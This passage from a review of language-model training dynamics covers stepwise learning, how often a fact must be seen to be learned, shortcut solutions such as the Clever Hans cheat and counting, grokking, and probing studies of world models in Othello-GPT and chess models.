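*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. It proposes a "domino" model instead, in which learning one skill allows learning of the next to begin. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects to treating skills as independent, and adds that the pieces researchers identify after training often don't correspond to anything a person would call a skill.

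Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short part of training and then levelled off. The drop came at similar times in runs that started from different random weights. Wang and colleagues could reconstruct how fast the total loss fell by using the distribution of these times and one average shape for the drop. However, they fitted a single step to every token. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, so many predictions probably depend on more than one piece of knowledge.

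### How often a fact must appear

Experiments with invented facts show how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports on models with 360 million parameters, trained on text that contained such facts at different frequencies. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found near-perfect recall after 1,000 exposures in artificial texts with a fixed structure.

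If a fact needs 1,000 exposures, a run of 10 trillion tokens can teach only facts that appear at least once every 10 billion tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states the general rule that a skill needing T examples and appearing with frequency p takes at least T/p tokens to learn. Repeating the data gives a model more practice, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repetition doesn't add rare skills that the corpus lacks.

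The models in *LMEnt* (2025) recalled frequent facts better overall, but there was no sharp cut-off in frequency. They learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

Frequency also affects how a model represents a relation, such as that between countries and their largest cities. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a linear function could capture such relations well enough that using it to edit the model's activations would change the model's answers. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often the two related items appeared together in the training data. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer joint appearances than one with 1 billion, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

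### What a learner with limited computation can extract

The entropy of text is a floor for a predictor with unlimited computing power. A text might give the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The product determines the primes, so a perfect predictor has no uncertainty about them, but a real model would have to factorise the number. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define structure and randomness relative to a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can sample the data X and calculate its probability within that limit, they choose the one that minimises

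|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The data's *epiplexity* is the length of the best program. It measures the structure that a limited learner can extract, while the second term measures what still looks random to that learner.

In the worked example, if adding the fact to the program takes 1,000 bits, the fact saves that many bits after about 1,200 occasions. There are 100 million occasions, so the ideal program would include it. Gradient descent doesn't search for this program, so a network might still fail to learn the fact.

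Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from how much the loss falls during training. It made up a tiny share of the total information in samples of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most and images the least. More than 99% of the information in images looked random to the models.

They also tested Sutskever's idea about detective stories. A novelist can choose the culprit first and add the clues afterwards, while a reader has to reason backwards from the clues. A random table determined how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. A transformer was given part of the table, then a long sequence generated from all of it. Its loss matched that of an ideal predictor that uses the visible part and estimates the rest from the sequence. The program that generated the data did no such estimation, so next-token training had produced a skill that the program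 didn't use.

Such inferences can require too much computation to learn. In a harder version, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the bits that a scrambling process starts from. The computation needed to reach the lowest loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

The format of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first gave a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model extracts. After further training on new tasks, the position-first model was about as good as the other at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. So when the data differ, a model with a higher loss can have learned more useful structure. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures only the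 amount of structure, which may not help with a given task.

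## Shortcuts and general solutions over the course of training

A partial rule can lower the loss almost as much as a representation of the world does, so whether a model ends up with a world model depends largely on which of the two gradient descent finds first and whether more training replaces the partial rule.

### Counting instead of tracking

Imagine a light switch and a sequence of 0s and 1s, where each 1 flips the switch and each 0 leaves it alone. The obvious way to keep track of the light is to update its state after every symbol:

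qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here q is the state, σ the symbol and δ the rule for changing the state. A recurrent network can apply δ at each step of a sequence of any length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the tokens it reads, so it can't use one layer for each step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows what it can do instead.

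One layer is enough for the light switch. An attention head gives equal weight to every symbol so far, which yields the number of 1s. The feed-forward network then determines whether that number is odd. The model never passes a state from one symbol to the next.

A more general method combines the steps in pairs. One layer merges each pair of neighbouring steps into a single step; two flips, for example, amount to doing nothing. The next layer merges the results, so seven layers can cover up to 128 steps. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can follow any system with finitely many states this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. For many systems, a fixed number of layers is enough. Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than steps, though they are exact in theory.

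In practice they do make mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using at most a million random sequences of 100 symbols, far too few to memorise the task. For every system, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences, though many runs were unstable.

Half the symbols in the light-switch training data were 1s. When Liu and colleagues changed that proportion in the test data, accuracy fell, especially on sequences with an unusual number of 1s. Counting would explain this, because the feed-forward network has to learn which counts are odd from the counts in its training data. Only about one in 30,000 random 100-symbol sequences has fewer than 30 or more than 70 1s. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network made no errors in either test, and neither did a transformer that had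 learned to write down the state after each symbol and attend mainly to recent tokens. So a transformer can use the step-by-step method, but ordinary training led to a different one.

The transformers that averaged the grid walker's moves may have the same weakness. A network can give the right state almost every time in familiar conditions and still lack a general model.

Training also helped the light-switch networks by giving them the correct state after every symbol, which language models seldom get. In a harder task, tracking the order of five shuffled objects, Liu and colleagues revealed the state at only some positions. When they revealed it at fewer positions, transformers often failed to find a good solution, but recurrent networks still found one.

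### Seeing the answer during training

Next-token training can keep a model from learning to look ahead. During training, a model predicts each token from the *correct* earlier tokens, a procedure known as teacher forcing, but when it generates text, it predicts from the tokens it has already written. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task on which this difference causes models to fail.

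Suppose two paths lead out of point 7, one through 3 and 9 to 4, the other through 5 and 2 to 8. The prompt lists the six links in random order and asks for the path from 7 to 8, so the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The numbers change with every example. The path is easy to find by working backward from 8, since only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5. But the model has to write the path starting from 7, so it must find the whole path before it writes the 5.

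Training goes wrong in two stages:

1. When the model has to predict the 2, it can already see the 5. It only needs to find the link that starts at 5 and copy the other end. The same look-up gives it the 8. The model learns this quickly, and from then on these tokens have almost no effect on its weights.
2. Only the 5 is left to teach the model to work backwards, and it requires every backward step at once. If one step is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so gradient descent gets no signal that the other steps are right. With K candidate operations for each of l steps, there are Kˡ combinations to search.

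Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, on up to 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new examples of the same kind, the models picked the right path about as often as they would have by chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

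Two changes to the training confirmed the explanation. Even models trained from scratch solved the task when the answer was written backwards. Some models solved the easier versions when uninformative tokens replaced the earlier answer tokens, and these models learned the end of the path first.

This failure is different from the accumulation of small errors as a model writes, a better-known objection raised by LeCun and others. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned to predict each token well. In the path task, the model never learns to predict the first step.

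The failure also shows that models don't always learn what would greatly reduce their loss. With two paths, guessing the first step adds a full bit of loss on every example. Models learn many facts that reduce the loss far less, but they don't learn the first step, because a partial solution doesn't reduce the loss.

### How fragile the failure is

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the same thing could happen with stories, in which an author plans the backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve. They did not test this, and later work gives some reason to doubt it.

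Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small transformers on 100 million freshly generated examples. The models could not learn the original task, even with nine points. They could learn it, still with teacher forcing, when the prompt named a random point on the right path instead of always the last one. Mixing paths of different lengths also worked. Both changes leave the cheat available but add easier versions of the same problem. For example, if the named point is next to the start, the model needs only one backward step, and it can progress from there to harder versions.

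In another of Frydenlund's experiments, the model had to write down the two ends of each path before giving its answer. At that stage it only had to follow a path, not choose between several. It solved the task in just 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing the path together, and that the task provides little evidence about planning. But all of Frydenlund's remedies became less reliable as the graphs grew, and the tests used no more than five paths or 15 points per path.

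*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the separate paths with a binary tree, so the model must choose at every fork and the look-up no longer works. Next-token training, which had stayed at 50% on two paths, then began to succeed. This fits both explanations, because the tree removes the cheat but also adds easier problems, such as the last fork before the goal, which requires much less looking ahead than the first. Training models to predict several tokens at once worked even better. The method by Teoh and colleagues, which adds prediction of the next activations, solved nearly all the original path tasks.

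### From a table of links to a map

The result is very different if the model has to memorise one fixed graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on the individual links of graphs with up to 50,000 points, so the models had to store the links in their weights instead of reading them from the prompt. The models also learned the first step towards the ends of 75% of the paths. When tested on the remaining ends, they named the correct first step up to 100% of the time in some graphs.

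The network had given points on the same path similar embeddings. To find the first step, it only had to pick the starting point whose embedding was closest to that of the goal, even though those two points had never appeared together in a link. This arrangement formed even in models trained on links alone. If the model had stored the links as a table, the task should have been as hopeless as before, because it would have had to chain up to ten look-ups with no help on the intermediate steps.

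A table would have fitted the links just as well, and it is quicker to learn. On tiny graphs, a wide network could store the links as a table after two steps of gradient descent, whereas the map-like arrangement took about 100 steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the obvious explanations for why networks learn the map anyway. They found that the networks had enough capacity for a table, and that the map formed even without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or weight decay, which keeps the weights small. In a simpler model, they traced the map to the leading eigenvectors of the links, as in the word maps of months and states. Why the map forms in transformers is still an open question.

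This is some of the best evidence that training can still build a global structure after a collection of separate facts already fits the data. But the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and the result held for large ones only when training presented each link in both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe results on similar reasoning in natural language as mixed.

### Grokking

The best-known example of this kind of change is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers that learned tasks such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. It soon gets every training sum right but does little better than chance on the test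 sums. After many more passes through the same training data, its accuracy on the test sums rises to nearly 100%.

Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found that it had learned to add by rotation. Their clock had p = 113 numbers. The network places each number a on several circles, using cos(wa) and sin(wa) with w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k differs between circles. It then combines the two inputs:

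cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and does the same for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On a circle with k = 1, the neighbouring number scores 0.998, so the network could easily confuse the two. With k = 30, the neighbour scores about −0.10. By adding the scores from several circles, the network makes the right answer stand out.

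Before this method takes over, the network in effect relies on a table of training sums. The table already makes the training loss nearly zero, so the loss gives little push towards anything else. Weight decay, however, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even after the loss has almost stopped changing. It favours the circles because a table needs capacity for each sum, while the circles handle all sums with the same few operations and so can give equally confident answers with smaller weights.

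The change is also more gradual than test accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method grew gradually while the network still answered from memory, and that test accuracy jumped as the memorised solution faded. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) likewise treats grokking as a competition between the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise.

Pretraining differs from a grokking experiment, which uses one exact rule and repeats a small data set hundreds or thousands of times. A language model trains on most of its text about once, and that text mixes many rules, facts and accidents of wording. The model has little chance to memorise everything before it learns general solutions, and its loss on new text stays close to its loss on training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that grokking could become more relevant as developers run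 out of good text and train for longer on what they have, but this is still a conjecture.

### Looking for grokking in a language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They took 10,000 pieces of its training text in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist science. They counted a piece as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low until the end of training. They then grouped the pieces by when they were memorised, paired each group with similar benchmark questions, and gave every checkpoint light instruction training so that it could answer the questions.

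The whole model did not begin to generalise at a single moment. But in the mathematics groups examined, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the matching training text had levelled off. The delay was longer for text that the model had taken longer to learn. The model also had to memorise much more text for mathematics and code than for common sense before its accuracy rose sharply.

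OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, a model that sends each input through only some of its parts. Li and colleagues found that, after the loss had settled, similar inputs came to use more similar sets of parts. Benchmark accuracy rose as these sets became more similar, with correlations of about −0.93 to −0.98 between accuracy and the difference between sets. But the comparison used at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun to rise, and any two quantities that change steadily over such a period will correlate strongly.

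The evidence for grokking is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Li and colleagues concentrated on questions that the model answered correctly by the end of training and grouped them by when the answers became correct, which almost guarantees a jump in each group. The training text and the questions were also different tasks, so the model may have needed longer to learn the harder one. And a piece of text could count as memorised before the model had seen it, if the model already predicted it well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called such cases generalisation. The study does show that abilities can improve after the loss on related text has stopped falling, but it doesn't show a model replacing a table of memorised answers with a general method, as models trained on modular addition do.

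### Grammar early, trivia late

Grammatical accuracy is among the first things to level off during training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested three models with about a billion parameters each on subject-verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy was near chance after 128 million tokens and above 90% after 4 billion, less than 2% of its training, and then stayed there. Pythia learned agreement with irregular plural subjects by about 1 billion tokens and agreement in sentences with a distracting clause by about 4 billion.

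However, a model's method can change while its accuracy stays the same. The accuracy of another of the models, OLMo, mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, yet its activations on these sentences kept changing up to 3 trillion. To see what such changes involve, Bayazit and colleagues trained a *crosscoder*, a network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. They then estimated how much each checkpoint's choice of verb depended on each feature.

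In Pythia, one early feature responded to the word piece "-ists", as in "elitists". It mattered after 1 and 4 billion training tokens, but much less after 286 billion. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", became important only at 4 billion. The ending "-ists" is a decent shortcut for predicting a plural verb, but the plural-noun feature covers many more cases. This looks like a small example of a general solution taking over from a partial rule. The researchers named these features by reading the texts that activated them most, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement.

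Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations use. Let pᵢ be the share of their variation along direction i. The effective number of directions is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure equals 100 if the variation is spread equally over 100 directions, and is close to 1 if nearly all of it is in one direction. In Pythia and OLMo-2 models, it fell quickly at the start of training, when the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again as the variation became concentrated in the leading directions. These phases were not visible in the loss, which fell throughout.

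During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. This match peaked near the end of the expansion, then stayed level or declined slightly. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both later phases, but accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions rose mostly in the last phase. Li and colleagues link this rise to learning from longer contexts. It may also have come late because the facts are rare.

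They also studied a much simpler linear model that they could analyse mathematically. It went through the same three phases, but only if some tokens were more frequent than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. It separated the frequent tokens first, and the final concentration came when it had to fit the rare ones into directions it already used. Li and colleagues note that the link between geometry and ability in the real models is only a correlation.

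### What determines the order

If the order in which models learn abilities depended mainly on how often the training data require them, models trained on different data should learn in different orders. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested 91 short tasks on about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models came from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint with more than 80% accuracy.

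The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, where 1 means an identical order. Two LLM360 models, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other with an emphasis on code, had a correlation of 0.87. The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about who a pronoun refers to, then to capitalize letters and form plurals, and then to translate. They learned multi-step arithmetic and other complex reasoning late. On tasks that required spelling a word backwards after another operation, scores usually stayed near zero throughout training.

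This agreement depends on how one defines learning. When the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They suggest that a weak model whose best score is low can get most of the way to that score early without being able to do the task. The fixed threshold may exaggerate the agreement, because all the tasks a model never learned are tied for last place. The study also didn't measure how often each skill was needed to predict the training data, and some skills may be common in almost any large collection of text.

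To test whether skills depend on earlier ones, the researchers chained simple tasks together, such as translating "hello" into French and writing the result in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, as expected. In 19 it appeared before one of its parts, and in three before both. But most of this order would appear even if learning one skill didn't help with another. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole chain right only 64% of the time, so it reaches the accuracy threshold later.

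The path-finding task gives stronger evidence of dependence because the researchers changed the training data and saw the effect. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes through the data to rule out grokking, and these models never learned the first step. Frydenlund's models learned it once the data included easier cases. So longer training may not help unless the model can learn from the data in steps that each lower the loss. Ordinary text contains many easy cases alongside hard ones, so Frydenlund expects the failure to be much weaker there.

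## Models trained on Othello and chess moves

In a board game, the world state is the board, and a short program can compute it after every move, whereas nobody can write down the full state of the world behind an ordinary text. A language model trained on game records gets only the names of moves. The records don't include the rules or mention that there is a board.

Othello suits this purpose because its rules are simple but it has far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens at C5, the white disc at D5 lies between black discs at C5 and E5, so it turns black. The game record contains only the token "C5", not whose turn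 it was or which disc changed colour. But as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, the moves and the fixed rules together determine exactly one board at every step.

### Reading and changing the board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its error rate, the share of its top-rated moves that were illegal, was 0.01%, compared with 93.29% before training. The same architecture trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To rule out memorisation, the paper also trained a model without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

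They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or more on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a nonlinear probe might compute the board by itself. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which is evidence against this. But it may have failed because random weights scramble the moves in a way that makes the board harder to compute, so the intervention is the more important test.

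For each intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and used gradient descent to adjust the model's activations, but not its weights, until the probe classified the square as holding a disc of the other colour. They did this in a middle layer and every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most likely moves and counted every wrong or missing square as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both measured against the edited board's legal moves.

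Another 1,000 test boards could never arise in legal play. On these, the edited model made 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game could have contained these boards, so the model can't have stored the right moves for them. This tests the model outside its training distribution, but only narrowly, because a board that is impossible as a whole can still consist of lines of discs that occur in training games.

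### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

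c = s · m

The model's activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Because the players alternate, the same activations mean black at one move and white at the next. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't reverse its reading depending on whose turn it is, and it can't recover the colour even if it can read ownership perfectly. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to report "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of colour, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

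This largely removes the worry about the probe, because a weighted sum of activations can't work out an Othello game by itself. The result for disc ownership also meets the condition Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set for a *learned* world model, that no equally simple function could read the same state from the input. The result for which squares are occupied doesn't meet it, because a linear function can read that from the list of moves.

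Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler intervention, changing a disc's owner by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. This is surprising, because a network with eight layers can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one set of flips at a time.

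The network's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. At that stage, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

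Othello-GPT also becomes less reliable towards the end of a game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the error rate of 0.01%, because the model's most likely move can still be legal.

### A chess model that estimates skill

Nanda and colleagues had little success with the model trained on human Othello games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that it had been trained on too few games, and turned to chess because human games are plentiful. Karvonen trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess. The larger model had 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. All 100 of the games that Karvonen checked differed from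 every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying stored games.

The model scored 64%, counting draws as half, against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Karvonen puts that setting at about 1300 on the Elo scale, which according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) normally runs from 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. By the Elo formula, a score of 64% corresponds to a lead of

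400 · log₁₀(0.64/0.36) ≈ 100 points

so the model played at roughly 1400. That is the level of a modest amateur, and below the average of 1690 in the games it had learned from.

Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of the squares, choosing among 13 possibilities for each, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then used the probes to delete from the activations the piece the model was about to move. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% for the unedited model. But the edits also blurred the positions of other pieces.

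Karvonen also looked for a representation of player skill in the chess model. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model that estimates the players' skill will predict moves better. The game records used for training contained no ratings. A linear probe on the trained model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

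To test whether the model uses this estimate, Karvonen subtracted its average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Adding the resulting vector raised the win rate in ordinary games only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%. Adding it helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. The unedited model probably played worse than it could because it was trained to predict the next token, and bad moves usually follow a bad opening.

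### A board computed from local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is often correct, because the new disc may have trapped the discs next to it. When it is wrong, later layers usually correct it.

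A reader's comment on the post explains why the network might need such rules. If the network finishes computing each board only in, say, layer 5, then the board after the previous move also becomes available only in layer 5. That is too late for the network to compute the current board by applying the latest flips to the previous one. The network must therefore work with unfinished boards, which rules that are usually right can supply. Liu, Ash and colleagues found similar shortcuts in transformers that tracked simpler systems.

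The next step is to work out the legal moves from the board. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that almost perfectly indicated whether one of the patterns for a particular square was present.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such neurons automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board using at most four yes-or-no questions in sequence. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern. On squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of the cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore have the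 specific effect the rules predict, but most moves stayed above the 1% threshold, so other parts of the network contribute too.

Othello-GPT appears to have both a world model and the "bags of heuristics" that *AGI Is Not Multimodal* presented as an alternative to it. The board can be read from the network, and editing it changes the network's predictions to match, which is enough to show that the network uses it. How the network computes the board is a separate question. A list of patterns can determine legal moves exactly, because a move in Othello is legal if and only if one of 1,036 patterns is present.

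The finding is evidence against Othello-GPT having a general model. The network seems to have learned the trapping rule separately for different parts of the board, whereas a person learns it once and applies it everywhere. Its rules could therefore fail on unusual combinations of discs. Lin and colleagues suggest that such cases may explain the remaining illegal predictions, but they did not test this. They also couldn't rule out that the network has learned a compact general method alongside the local rules.

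### How many games it takes

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on different numbers of Othello games. When the models were trained from scratch on 2,000 random games, 36% to 74% of the moves they predicted were illegal. The rate was still 8% to 16% after 2 million games, and it fell below 0.1% only with the full set of more than 20 million. Even then, 3% to 6% of moves were illegal when the models had to produce two in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language usually made the models worse at Othello.

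They also compared the models' internal representations of the same games. After finding the best linear mapping from one model to another, they measured cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.97. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It is weaker in one important respect, though, because the models compared had seen only 20,000 games, and 27 to 38% of their moves on random games were illegal. Models that play this badly can hardly all represent the board accurately. Their representations could still be similar because they all encode simpler things, such as how far the game has progressed and which squares are occupied.

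Yuan and Søgaard also found that the representations of neighbouring squares tend to be similar. The representations therefore reflect some of the board's layout, but this could come from which moves tend to occur together, just as word counts can produce maps of cities.

### Models trained on expert play

The kind of games in the training data matters as well as the number. In random games, any legal move can come next, so the best predictor gives every legal move some probability and illegal moves none. In expert games, terrible legal moves are about as rare as illegal ones, so learning to distinguish between them does little to improve prediction.

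Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested both of the original Othello models for consistency. If two openings lead to the same board, the same moves must be legal afterwards. The model trained on random games mostly passed this test, but the one trained on championship games failed it for most pairs of openings. They then replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones. The random-game model still completed nearly every game legally, while the championship model mostly produced invalid games after even a few replacements. The two models had looked similar in next-move tests and with probes. The championship model had also seen far fewer games, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expert play from that of a small data set.

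Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, give a more favourable account of models trained on expert games. They tested the championship Othello model and a similar chess model on random legal games, which neither had seen in training. The Othello model predicted a legal next move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. Even the average accuracy is compatible with the model's failure to complete altered games. If each move had an independent 95% chance of being legal, only about 8% of 50-move continuations would be entirely legal.

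Rohekar and colleagues wanted to know whether the models represent which earlier moves made a later one possible. They start from a simple causal model in which each move depends on earlier moves and on an independent contribution of its own:

X = GX + U, and so X = (I − G)⁻¹U

X contains a value for each move, U the independent contributions, and G the strength of each direct effect. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ adds up direct and indirect effects. The last attention layer of a transformer also multiplies a matrix, the attention weights A, by values. Rohekar and colleagues therefore rescale each row of A so that its diagonal entry is 1, and treat the result as an estimate of (I − G)⁻¹. They use this estimate to calculate how strongly the moves correlate, and remove the link between two moves if no correlation remains after accounting for other moves.

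In one Othello game, White's first move didn't depend on Black's opening move, but Black's second move was possible only because the opening move had flipped a disc. The recovered graph linked Black's two moves and did not link White's first move to the opening move.

They also scored how clearly the tests separated related moves from unrelated ones. In both games, the models predicted legal moves more often when this score was high. Removing the attention heads with the lowest scores also did less damage than removing those with the highest.

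This evidence is interesting, but it doesn't fully support the claim in the title. The graph shows which moves depend on each other but doesn't contain the board. A familiar position could produce both clearer attention patterns and better predictions, without the patterns causing the better predictions. Removing heads is a better test, but it shows only that heads with clear structure matter more. The paper also assumes that attention in the last layer is equivalent to causal effects, but that layer receives values that earlier layers have already mixed.

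### Opponents that look for mistakes

Even a model that almost always predicts legal moves can be led to predict illegal ones when someone searches for its weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models on different data and with different training objectives, and had each play against a program that made only legal moves. In the most effective attack, the program always chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Every model made errors. The model that learned next-token prediction from 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of contests against this attack and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random. With only 500,000 training games, it did so in 95% of contests against the random opponent.

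These numbers sound worse than they are, because a single mistake anywhere in a game counts as a failure. A model with Karvonen's rate of 99.8% legal moves would still have about an 11% chance of making at least one illegal move in a game where it makes 60 moves. But the numbers show that none of these models had learned the rules of chess completely.

Balogh and Jelasity also report that the boards they could read from the activations had no causal role in most of their models. In the model trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible caused illegal replies in 54% of contests, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random.

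This result seems to contradict Karvonen's successful edits because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where little computation remains that could use a board. In Karvonen's eight-layer model, an edit to layer 5 alone made 85.5% of the moves legal on the changed board, compared with 42.5% for an edit to the last layer alone, which is almost the same as no edit. The model probably uses the board in its middle layers and mostly no longer uses it by the last.

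### How games differ from text

The Othello experiments show that a network can learn the rules and the board together from move names alone. But games can't show whether text carries enough information about the world, because they meet that condition by design. The moves determine the board completely, and no player misreports a move or leaves one out.

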